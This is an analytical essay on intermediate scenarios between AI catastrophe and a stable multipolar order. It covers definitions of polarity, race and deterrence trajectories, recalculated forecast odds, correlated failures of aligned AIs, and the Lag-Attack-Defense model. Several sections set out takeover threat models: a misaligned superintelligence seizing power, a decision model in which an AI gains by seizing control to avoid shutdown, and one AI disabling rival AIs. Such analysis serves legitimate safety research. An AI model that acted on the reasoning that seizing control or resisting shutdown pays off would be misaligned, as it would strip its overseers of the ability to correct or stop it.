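# Between catastrophe and a stable multipolar order: intermediate scenarios for advanced AI

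## What lies between catastrophe and a stable balance of AI power?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts; many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most forecasts of how such systems will affect world politics end in one of three outcomes. In a unipolar outcome, one actor or unified coalition gains a lasting ability to impose its will on all others. In a multipolar outcome, several independent actors hold advanced AI in a lasting balance where none can overpower the rest. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Writers often attribute such a catastrophe to misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

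The world could spend years or decades on an intermediate trajectory, a course of events that has neither ended in existential catastrophe nor settled into a lasting order, whether of one power or of several. Nobody knows how long such a period would last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that many people now expect this within a decade. An intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research, could then shorten the period considerably. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

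The contrast between unipolar and multipolar AI futures goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Scholars of international relations had long used "polarity" to count great powers, and Bostrom applied the idea to a world with machines more capable than people. He already had a term for the unipolar case, "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

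One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to disarm or overrule every rival without unacceptable losses. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one participant suggested that the United States may have had such a lead just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany and recovered, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Neither could prove the point, and a government assessing a rival's AI programme would have the same difficulty judging whether a lead was decisive.

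Multipolarity has a much less demanding definition. *Superintelligence 17*, a later post from the same reading group, summarises it as "a situation where no single agent takes over the world", and Raemon and Dakara use almost the same words in *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry on the AI Alignment Forum. This definition only excludes a takeover by a single agent. It doesn't require the situation to last, so it covers both today's world and an AI race in its final week. The definition at the start includes the words "and this lasts" because nearly every scenario between catastrophe and a stable balance would otherwise count as multipolar.

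### What "multipolar" counts

Even when its definition includes duration, "multipolar" leaves open what the poles are. Writers count at least three things as poles: AI systems, the controllers of those systems, and armed powers.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence will shape the future or several will, and they tentatively prefer several. Suppose each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system wins, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler, but if there are many systems, roughly ten percent of them would be friendly, and humans could ally with those. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that long wars among the systems could spoil this result.

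The argument depends on each system's chance of sharing humanity's values being independent of the others'. If fifty governments each ran a copy of the same model, the copies would probably all share those values or all fail to, so the fifty armed powers would count as one pole for the purposes of the argument.

Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing Ways AI Can Be "Concentrated"* (2024) separates the concentration of AI development, of AI services, and of control over what the systems do. A handful of companies can build all the leading models while millions of customers decide what tasks the models perform. Barnett thinks the distinction also matters for catastrophe, because a single misaligned agent stronger than everyone else combined is less likely if control stays dispersed.

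A commenter objected that the three are links in a chain, since whoever owns the models and the hardware can cut everyone else off. Barnett compared AI providers to companies that rent out servers, which rarely use the power they have in theory because they depend on their customers' money and are bound by contracts. He conceded that observers could be wrong about who was in charge, and that a government could nationalise the business. His reply holds in ordinary times, but the commenter's description seems more accurate in an emergency, when revenue and contracts matter less. Anyone counting controllers should therefore specify which conditions they assume.

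*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes the number of AI systems from the number of people controlling them. One person can delegate to one or several systems, and so can a group of people. When people within a company disagree about how to use its only powerful model, for example, there are multiple controllers but still one system.

Most writers on geopolitics call a world multipolar if it has several armed powers, so even a world with a single superintelligence can qualify. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay on how AI might redistribute power among states, includes a story in which the nuclear-armed states agree to move all development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, into one datacentre complex. Inspections assure each member that no other is secretly gathering power or smuggling out the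 model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The project eventually builds a superintelligence designed to please all the member governments, and their wishes shape the rest of history. The essay classes this outcome as multipolar because no one nation ever holds a decisive strategic advantage.

*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post from 2026, imagines rivals who cannot tell which of them would win a contest, so they have AIs negotiate a deal. Each gives up hard power in return for the best terms it can get, and AIs enforce the bargain. The post treats the result as a singleton, just as if one country had outgrown the rest. This is consistent with Bostrom's definition, since he wrote that a democratic world republic could be a singleton and that a singleton may contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals.

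So two very similar coalitions fall into opposite categories. The joint project has one AI system but as many controllers as member governments. The number of armed powers depends on whether the members keep forces that would still matter against a superintelligence, which is unclear from the story. Two forecasters could agree on every detail of this future and still report different odds of a "multipolar outcome". The label would matter little to a country without nuclear weapons, because a bloc it cannot resist would decide its future either way.

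A more useful test is whether a member could leave with enough AI and weapons to resist the remaining members. If so, the coalition is an agreement among several powers. Otherwise it is a single power in which several governments vote, which is unipolar by the definition given at the start. The joint project looks closer to unipolar on this test, because all frontier development happens at one site and a departing member would take little with it.

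### Three measures of a middle state

Since the labels are this unreliable, it helps to describe any middle state by how many actors are at the frontier, how much they coordinate, and how long the arrangement is likely to last.

The number of actors can range from one to very many. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes a single dominant AI, a small "AI-oligopoly", and a "fully diluted" world of countless AIs. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also describes a spectrum, with a few governments running separate national projects near the middle, along with looser arrangements among companies, nonprofits and public-interest groups.

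*ARCHES* gives reasons to expect the number of frontier actors to rise: outsiders will want a share in any powerful system, its creators may fall out over how to use it, its owners can make money by selling copies, and other research groups will try to replicate it. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger over time, even when everyone follows the same growth path. Whether a follower still counts as a frontier actor therefore depends on its lag, meaning how far it trails the leader in time, and on how much changes during that lag. A six-month lag may matter far more during an intelligence explosion than during a decade of slow progress.

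The actors themselves may disagree about how much AI power each has, and two governments could each believe they are ahead. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often measure the wrong things.

Coordination ranges from none, through tacit restraint and formal agreements with verification (checks that the parties keep their word), to a merged command. A scenario's place on this scale should depend on what the parties can rely on each other to do, which may fall well short of what they all want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing between racing and pausing, includes a situation where both would rather pause together than race together. Because each fears that the other will keep racing while it pauses, they may both race anyway.

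At its upper end, this measure of coordination overlaps with the number of actors. Bostrom held that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. If several actors coordinate closely enough, they become one, which is why the joint datacentre project has two labels.

Duration is the hardest of the three to define. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts a balance as multipolar only if no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of the twenty-first century. The paper describes catastrophe as the most likely ending. It treats a global moratorium or a regime of mutual sabotage threats as an intermediate state, and says neither is likely to delay superintelligence by more than a few decades. By that standard the Cold War would also have been an intermediate state, even though it lasted roughly forty-five years. Any cut-off date is somewhat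 arbitrary, so it is more informative to ask what would end the arrangement and whether that ending is built in. A race ends when someone gets far enough ahead, if nothing else ends it sooner. A moratorium has no built-in ending, but it can fail because its members cheat or stop believing in it.

This also separates two kinds of "middle" outcome that people tend to conflate. Races and moratoria are transitions to something else. A permanent cold war, in which hostile powers kept improving their AI and aiming weapons at one another without any of them gaining the upper hand, would meet every condition of a multipolar outcome. It would be in the middle only in that it is worse than peace and better than extinction. Whether such a standoff could last is disputed, and some writers think one side would eventually break it.

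A lasting order can also be bad without anyone seizing power or starting a war. Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios, as *Superintelligence 17* summarises it, considers a lightly regulated economy with strong property rights and cheap machine workers. In this scenario, human wages fall to about the price of the machines, possibly below what a person needs to live on, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. In reply, the post quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects machines to keep complementing human workers. The main question about a transitional state is where it leads, while for an enduring one it is whether people could live with it and whether anyone could still change it.

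### Five trajectories

Five trajectories cover much of the range between catastrophe and a stable balance of power. In an open race, states and their leading companies push for the most capable systems with no agreed limits. Under deterrence by sabotage, each power threatens to disable any rival project that seems about to pull far ahead, by cyberattack or physical strikes. A partial agreement limits some dangerous activities, perhaps the largest uses of compute (the specialised chips and calculations used to train and run AI), and allows competition elsewhere. Wide diffusion puts advanced AI in the hands of many states, companies and groups. In the last trajectory, power is balanced between states but concentrated within them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could concentrate power within countries as well as between them, because a ruler whose army and officials are obedient machines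 no longer needs people's cooperation.

| Trajectory | Actors at the frontier | Coordination | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | Few | Little or none | Short, because a decisive lead would end it |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Few | Tacit, through threats | Years to decades, if the threats stay credible |
| Partial agreement | Few | Formal but incomplete | Years to decades, depending on verification |
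| Wide diffusion | Many | Patchy | Very uncertain |
| Balance abroad, concentration at home | Few states, each under a small group | Varies between states; tight control inside them | Possibly very long |

The open race is the scenario that politicians talk about most, at least in the United States, but it may not describe both superpowers. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They worry that American talk of a race could help start one, and that a rival might win it, it might set off a war, or humans might lose control of the systems they were hurrying to build.

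The last row can overlap with any of the others, because it describes what happens inside states and the other four mostly describe what happens between them. Two governments could keep to a partial agreement for decades while a small group in each country took over the army and the civil service, and the number of states would stay the same.

A trajectory also doesn't determine its outcome. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* has two stories that begin in almost the same way, with rivals discovering that a nuclear-armed state is secretly close to a decisive strategic advantage. In one, the rivals underestimate the danger, accept token concessions and hold back from serious sabotage. The state's project uses the extra months to finish, and its leaders rule. In the other, the rivals threaten enough to win concessions that actually equalize the states' positions, and the leading state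 joins a multinational project.

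## Does a multipolar outcome depend on avoiding catastrophe?

The claim that a lasting balance of power depends on avoiding catastrophe can mean several things. It may be true by definition, since people have to be around to hold the power. It may also be a claim about cause and effect, because an AI takeover would end any balance among human powers. The claim is false for disasters that humanity survives, some of which could even keep rivals evenly matched. The number of powers may also make a catastrophe more or less likely.

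### Definition and cause

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* defines a multipolar outcome as one that avoids existential catastrophe. It acknowledges in a footnote that superintelligences could set up their own unipolar or multipolar order after destroying or disempowering humanity, but it classifies such orders as existential catastrophes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI systems as the poles and expect superintelligences to shape the future "more or less exclusively". On their definition, several AIs fighting over a planet without people would still be a multipolar outcome.

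The definition of a multipolar outcome can affect a forecast more than any disagreement about the facts. The essay gives a 25 percent chance to a balance among human powers and 58 percent to catastrophe. If every one of those catastrophes ended with several AIs in a lasting balance, a forecaster who counted both kinds of balance as multipolar could report an 83 percent chance of a multipolar outcome while agreeing with the essay about what would happen.

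If existential catastrophe includes humanity's permanent loss of control, no multipolar outcome can follow one. Under this definition, it is hard to classify an outcome in which several AIs hold all the real power but treat people well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would count that as safe for humanity, but anyone who thinks control means being able to overrule the AIs would still have to call it a catastrophe.

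The causal claim depends on timing. In the comments under *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a reader objected that the essay assumed a nation could gain a decisive strategic advantage before AI threatened everyone's existence. The author replied that the most likely outcome was an AI takeover while the nations were still trying to beat each other, or failing to coordinate. In the essay's scenario for this outcome, a nuclear-armed state secretly rushes towards a decisive advantage and cuts corners on safety until a misaligned superintelligence takes over, before any balance among humans has begun to form. The essay compares this scenario to the "race" ending of the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*.

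A takeover could also come later and end an existing balance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the first advanced AI may be safe enough, with catastrophic misalignment appearing only in more powerful successors. Rendall and colleagues add that an aligned system, one that pursues the goals its designers intended, may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. They also worry that early success would make governments complacent, as they think decades without a nuclear war have done.

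So a balance has to keep avoiding catastrophe for as long as it exists, and small risks add up. The essay gives even odds that superintelligence will exist by the end of 2031, and it requires a multipolar outcome to last until at least the end of the century. Over those 69 years, a one percent annual risk of takeover would give a balance only even odds of surviving. For a three-in-four chance, the essay's figure for multipolar attempts, the risk would have to average about 0.4 percent a year.

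### Disasters that humanity survives

None of this applies to a catastrophe that leaves humanity in control. When another reader commented that global nuclear war isn't an existential catastrophe, the essay's author agreed and moved the discussion of it elsewhere. In the revised version, a nuclear war could set civilisation back by decades or centuries, and people would probably then face a similar fork.

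If the fork really were the same, war would change the date of the outcome and leave the odds alone. Let *w* be the chance that war interrupts each approach to the fork. The chance of eventually reaching a multipolar outcome is then

0.25 × (1 − *w*) × (1 + *w* + *w*² + …) = 0.25

for any *w* below one. Each war sends history back to the start, and the next attempt has the same prospects as the last.

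It seems unlikely that the second fork would be so similar. As Rendall and colleagues note, a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and an AI race would make a war over the island more likely. Such a war could destroy factories that several powers depend on and so shrink the leader's advantage. It could also leave one power with most of the surviving chips. An AI accident might do less damage but still change the politics, as in a scenario from the research organisation RAND where an accident halts development. If everyone stops at once, a leader may keep its lead but lose the chance to extend it.

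The essay counts an outcome as multipolar if no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage before 2101. Taken literally, that would include a nuclear war in 2030 that set technology back by a century. The author clearly means to treat such a war as a delay, but the example shows why the absence of a dominant power is a weak test of success.

### The 17, 25 and 58 percent forecast

Four inputs produce the essay's forecast. It supposes that the leading AI project attempts a unipolar outcome with probability 2/3 and a multipolar one with probability 1/3. Attempts at a unipolar outcome avoid existential catastrophe 1/4 of the time, while attempts at a multipolar one avoid it 3/4 of the time. The rest is multiplication:

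- Unipolar outcome: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17 percent
- Multipolar outcome: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 percent
- Existential catastrophe: 1 − 1/6 − 1/4 = 7/12, or about 58 percent

If humanity avoids catastrophe, then, the chance of a multipolar outcome is 1/4 divided by 5/12, which is 60 percent. This may look like a finding that survival and a balance of power go together. It is closer to an assumption. The odds of a multipolar outcome against a unipolar one, given survival, are the odds of the two attempts multiplied by the ratio of their safety:

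(1/3 ÷ 2/3) × (3/4 ÷ 1/4) = 1/2 × 3 = 3/2

If the two routes were equally safe, the second factor would be one and the multipolar share would fall to a third, whatever the level of risk. With these odds of attempting each route, survival is more likely to come through a multipolar balance only if the multipolar route is more than twice as safe as the other.

Changing one input at a time gives the following results, rounded to whole percentages.

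| Assumption | Unipolar | Multipolar | Catastrophe | Multipolar share, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's inputs | 17% | 25% | 58% | 60% |
| Both routes equally safe, same total risk | 28% | 14% | 58% | 33% |
| Unipolar attempts avoid catastrophe half the time | 33% | 25% | 42% | 43% |
| Multipolar attempts avoid catastrophe half the time | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% |
| A quarter of surviving unipolar bids end in shared power | 13% | 29% | 58% | 70% |
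| Half of the multipolar outcomes are really unipolar | 29% | 13% | 58% | 30% |

The last two rows change how the outcomes are classified but not the risk of catastrophe. The essay's table treats every attempt that avoids catastrophe as achieving its intended outcome, but two of the essay's stories begin as unipolar attempts and end differently. In one, rivals force the leading state into a joint project. In the other, a state wins a decisive advantage and then gives it up, letting all humans have roughly equal input into the future. The essay also counts the joint datacentre project as multipolar, although it is arguably a single power. If such projects account for half of the essay's 25 percent, survival under a dominant power becomes much more likely than survival in a multipolar order.

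The essay gives two reasons for considering the multipolar route three times as safe. A bid for dominance encourages cutting corners on safety, and its winner could misuse the result. Rendall and colleagues support the first reason in more detail. Building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race takes time and money away from safety research. Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to share that research and for the public to debate the risks. Where developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

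*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes three barriers between a state and victory in a race to superintelligence: war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power at home that is probably incompatible with democratic checks. A state with a 63 percent chance of getting past each barrier would have about a 1/4 chance of getting past all three, which happens to match the essay's figure. The match is misleading because a state can fail at the first or last barrier without an existential catastrophe. A war may leave most of humanity alive, and a dictatorship that controls its superintelligence is a grim unipolar outcome.

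Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argued in 2024 that American dominance would be safer because a healthy lead would leave room to slow down and work on alignment during an intelligence explosion. He hoped that the United States could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose. They see little sign of such concern in the current administration. Their objections are strong, but they concern how governments are likely to behave. A cautious leader with a long lead might well do better than the essay's 1/4, and in the table, raising that figure to 1/2 is enough to make a unipolar outcome more likely than a multipolar one.

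Even if 3/4 and 1/4 are accurate, they don't measure how much safer a government would become by switching routes. Governments would be more likely to attempt a joint project if AI were advancing slowly, if they already trusted each other, or if a warning had frightened them. Each of these conditions would also make catastrophe less likely whichever route they took. Some of the gap between the two figures may therefore be due to these conditions rather than the joint project itself, and a treaty signed during a frantic race wouldn't create them.

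The inputs are best read as one writer's rough estimates, given as round fractions. There is little evidence that could make them more precise. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

### Would many AIs be safer than one?

The number of powers can affect the risk at two stages. Rendall and colleagues focus mainly on the period before superintelligence, when several developers are racing to build it, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein focus on the period afterwards, when one or several superintelligences exist. A reader could agree with both and want fewer developers racing now and more superintelligences later, although it isn't clear how to get several superintelligences without a race among several developers.

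Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument does not support the essay's figure of 3/4 either. The essay expects multipolar attempts to be safer for reasons that concern corner-cutting and misuse, not the number of AIs. Its joint project might produce only one superintelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would call that outcome unipolar, and in their thought experiment any single AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values.

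With twenty AIs, each having an independent ten percent chance of being aligned with humanity, the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

If the twenty AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, as copies of one model probably would be, the figure stays at ten percent. The expected share of aligned AIs is a tenth whether their outcomes are linked or independent, but the spread differs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein appeal to the law of large numbers, by which the aligned share of a large population settles near ten percent. That law doesn't hold when every AI turns out the same way.

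Reality probably lies between these extremes. Twenty AIs might belong to four families, each built on one underlying model with an independent ten percent chance of being aligned. The chance of at least one aligned AI would then be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. With two families, perhaps one American and one Chinese, it would be only 19 percent.

Current models from different companies don't err independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers had become known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the models share much of their training data and have similar architectures and similar training on human feedback. However, part of the correlation comes from how the paper measures error, as a model's forecast minus the actual result, because the result is the same for all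 three models. Three models that answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing in common.

Programming gives a cleaner comparison of models' errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages. Code from different models failed the same tests far more often than it would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five versions improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, which weakens the case for relying on superintelligences to disagree with one another.

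These are mistakes about facts and code, and two systems could make the same programming errors while pursuing different goals. The methods developers use to shape those goals are more relevant to the argument. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. Ten independent safeguards, each with a ten percent chance of failing, would all fail once in ten billion cases. If their failures were perfectly correlated, they would all fail one time in ten, and the nine extra safeguards would add nothing. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and seven ways of failing, such as a sudden jump in capability or an unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses but differ enough to make some combinations worthwhile.

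Their analysis is theoretical and concerns several techniques applied to one system. It also applies to several systems if their developers use similar techniques, as they largely do now. Training on human feedback is standard at many companies, so a sudden jump in capability that made this method fail at one would probably make it fail at the others too. Rival governments working in secret might use more varied techniques, but espionage and copying would reduce the differences. With a ten percent chance for each of twenty AIs, the overall chance could therefore be well below 88 percent, but the evidence is too thin to say how far below.

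### How many aligned AIs would be enough?

The 88 percent figure also assumes that one aligned AI out of twenty could protect humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned AIs but don't say how large it would have to be. The binomial distribution shows that the figure depends heavily on that size.

| Aligned AIs needed, out of 20 | All independent | Four families of five | One shared fate |
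|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 34% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 34% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 34% | 10% |
| 11 | Almost 0 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 0.01% | 10% |

Independence helps if one or two aligned AIs are enough for safety. But suppose each AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned, and safety requires a quarter of them to be. Twenty independent AIs are then more dangerous than a single one, because the aligned share will usually be close to a tenth and seldom reach a quarter. Adding more independent AIs would make this worse. The objection that the AIs' alignment may be correlated weakens the argument when one aligned AI is enough, but correlation helps when the threshold is high. If most of the AIs must be aligned, it is safer for them to be all aligned or all misaligned, since that gives a ten percent chance of safety.

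Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that humanity might still have influence as part of a coalition even if most of the AIs were misaligned. Small states manage this in international politics, but they have votes, territory or bases to offer, and it is less clear what people could offer a superintelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that bargaining between humans and AIs requires a balance of power. Two countries that can destroy each other have a reason to negotiate, but they lose it once one can destroy the other with high certainty. The paper compares AIs to an invasive species because developers design them to do what humans do. AIs that could do everything humans do would have little need for humans as allies.

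In practice, then, people's bargaining power would mostly belong to the aligned AIs. These could protect people if a tenth of the world's AI power were enough to hold off the rest, or at least to deter an attack. This is plausible where defence takes few resources, but much less so for a threat like an engineered pathogen, because nineteen aligned AIs might struggle to contain one released by a single misaligned AI.

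The aligned AIs might also hold less than a tenth of the power. If safety takes extra time, careless developers will tend to finish first, and their systems will have longer to gather resources. Rendall and colleagues make a related point about states, which are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests. States that don't put power first may lose influence to rivals that do. An AI that faithfully served one government would be aligned in the ordinary sense, but people in a rival country would have little reason to consider it friendly.

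### When the AIs fight

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that wars among AIs could harm humanity, and that gambling once on a single AI might be safer if conflict would be persistent. How much conflict it would take to reverse their conclusion depends on how many aligned AIs are enough to protect people. Suppose one is enough, the twenty are independent, and wars among them kill bystanders in a fraction *c* of the worlds where people would otherwise have been safe. Many AIs are still safer than one as long as 0.88 × (1 − *c*) is greater than 0.10, so wars would have to kill bystanders in almost nine tenths of those worlds to make the single AI safer. With four families, the limit drops to about seven tenths. If either all the AIs are aligned or none are, any risk from conflict makes the single AI safer.

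These limits become easier to reach over time. A two percent annual risk of a war that kills everyone would reduce the 88 percent to below ten percent in a little over a century. By contrast, the single AI in the thought experiment is either friendly or not, so that risk is taken only once.

Aligning every AI wouldn't remove the danger of conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that well-meaning people often get drawn into conflicts, and that AIs acting for them could be too. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI booking systems that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and people go hungry outside half-empty restaurants. The paper also cites pricing algorithms that learned, in a simulated market, to keep prices above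 the competitive level without communicating. These harms fall far short of extinction, but they show that a group of AIs can behave badly even when each one does what its owner wants.

*Against racing to AGI* suggests that as the risk of takeover falls, the risk of misuse may rise, since good evidence that AI won't rebel would also make it a more reliable weapon and could raise the chance that somebody uses it to do terrible things. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online post about this worry, concludes that humanity could survive several superintelligences under human control if there were only a handful, held by a few governments. The reasoning resembles the 88 percent calculation in reverse. If each of five controllers has an independent 5 percent chance of doing something catastrophic, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent. With twenty controllers, it is 64 percent.

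Formal work on several AIs that might each try to seize power has not got very far. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models one AI and one human authority. The AI earns one unit of reward per period and multiplies the value of each later period by a discount factor *γ*. While it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability *p* in each period. It can instead seize control at a one-time cost *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. Cooperation is worth

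1 ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

and seizing control is worth

*γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − *C*

With *γ* at 0.99 and *p* at one percent, cooperation is worth about 50 units to the AI and a takeover without losses is worth 99. The AI therefore gains by seizing control unless it would lose more than about 49 units in the process. Saklakov argues that if an AI would lose nothing by a takeover, and both sides know it, there is no stable peace, because either the humans would shut the AI down first or it would act before they could.

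Saklakov conjectures that, among several AIs, a single one with nothing to lose from seizing power could destabilise the whole system. If that is right, safety requires all twenty AIs to be aligned, or at least to have good reasons not to seize power. This is the bottom row of the table, where safety is close to hopeless if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. Saklakov adds that two aligned AIs might still fight over small differences in their goals.

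One reason to doubt the conjecture is that the model assumes a takeover always succeeds, whereas rivals could make it fail. Suppose that attempting a takeover does not itself reduce the AI's rewards, but failing ends them. With the same numbers as before, the AI gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 51 percent, because cooperation is worth roughly 0.51 × 99 units. Rivals who could stop half of all attempts would therefore just barely remove the motive. But the same rivals might attack an AI that had done nothing. If their presence raised the risk of shutdown from one percent per period to five, cooperation would be worth only about 17 units, and a 17 percent chance of success would be enough to make a takeover worth attempting. In this model, rivals deter a takeover when the AI expects to be punished for an attempt and otherwise left alone.

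## What decides whether one actor pulls decisively ahead?

Rivals can stop a bid for dominance only if they are ready in time. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build the Lag-Attack-Defense model around this idea, with lengths of time as its only inputs. They use it to identify which quantities matter when a leader wants to disarm everyone else, although most of the values are still unknown.

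### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Two power-seeking AIs appear, one after the other. Each goes through a "takeoff", which begins when the AI comes into existence and ends when it is acting on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The leader then prepares an attack while the follower prepares a defence. An attack permanently disables a rival without a defence and fails against a rival that has one. The model has four durations:

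- **Takeoff time (TT):** how long takeoff lasts, which is the same for both AIs.
- **Lag time (LT):** the time from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the follower's.
- **Attack time (AT):** how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT):** how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack at TT + AT, and the follower is safe from LT + TT + DT. The leader therefore wins if TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which simplifies to

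AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time delays both sides equally, so the winner is the same whether takeoff lasts one week or ten years, as long as the other three durations stay the same. Those durations might change, though, since whatever made takeoff fast could also make attacks fast.

The leader is certain to win if the lag alone is longer than the attack time, because it strikes before the follower has finished taking off. It is also certain to win if defence takes longer than attack, even with almost no lag. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, a forecaster who expects a lag of months, and attack and defence times of days, gives a 92 percent probability to the cases where the leader is certain to win. The leader's overall chance of winning is at least that high, since lag and defence time can add up to more than the attack time even when each is shorter.

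A forecaster can also give each duration a normal distribution, as in the paper's two numerical cases. The table shows means, with standard deviations in brackets. The unit could be days.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Almost 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.3% |

In the second case, lag and defence together average 18 days, 12 days less than the average attack time. The standard deviation of the difference is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the leader wins only if the difference is almost 2.8 standard deviations from its average in the leader's favour. If the average lag were 27 days instead of 15, the leader's chance would be even, and at 39 days it would be 99.7 percent. The chance changes this sharply because the standard deviations are small, but nobody can predict the length of an unprecedented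 attack to within a few days. If the standard deviation of the attack time were 15 days, the leader's chance with the original 15-day lag would rise from 0.3 percent to about 22 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the lag and the defence time will probably both exceed the attack time. For defence, they rely on cybersecurity research. An attacker needs only one hole that the defender has missed, so attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. With enough investment, a defender may find nearly all the holes, and the advantage can shift to the defender.

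Recent evidence from software supports the first half of this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's findings, describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. For about $1,000 each, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates. Defence was slower than attack because a fix protects users only once they install it. But permanently disabling a rival's AI, including all its backups, would be much harder than breaking into a browser.

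One of the remedies Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest, restricting the resources available to AIs, would fail if defence takes longer than attack. The restriction would slow both attack and defence but leave the follower's lag behind the leader unchanged. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the lag is 51 days, so the leader can attack one day before the follower's defence is ready. Scarcity then makes both take 50% longer. The attack now takes 150 days and the defence 75, so the follower is ready 24 days before the attack. This works because attack was slower than defence to begin with. If attack took 50 days and defence 100, the same scarcity would increase the leader's margin.

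### Relaxing the assumptions

The simple model makes eight assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fixed roles | Only the leader can attack, and only the follower can defend |
| Automatic behaviour | Each acts as soon as it can |
| Positional awareness | Both know which of them is ahead |
| Two agents | No other AIs are involved |
| Deterministic outcomes | Attacks always beat undefended rivals and never beat defended ones |
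| One round | A single exchange settles the matter |
| Private deliberation | Neither knows what the other has chosen to do |
| No bargaining | The two cannot avoid conflict by making a deal |

The later parts of the paper drop the first four and discuss the others more briefly. Without automatic behaviour, the leader weighs its chance of success, *p*, against what it could gain or lose. It attacks if

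*p* × U(win) + (1 − *p*) × U(fail) > U(no attack)

where U is the value the leader places on each result. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the follower alone is worth 20, and a failed attack is worth 10. The leader will then attack if its chance of success is above 11 percent. If failure is worth −80, it needs 56 percent, and at −1,000 it needs 93 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention lost trade and retaliation as possible costs of failure, and they expect leaders to attack unless these costs are substantial. The follower's choice is easier. Being caught without a defence is so bad that even a small chance of finishing one in time makes it worth trying.

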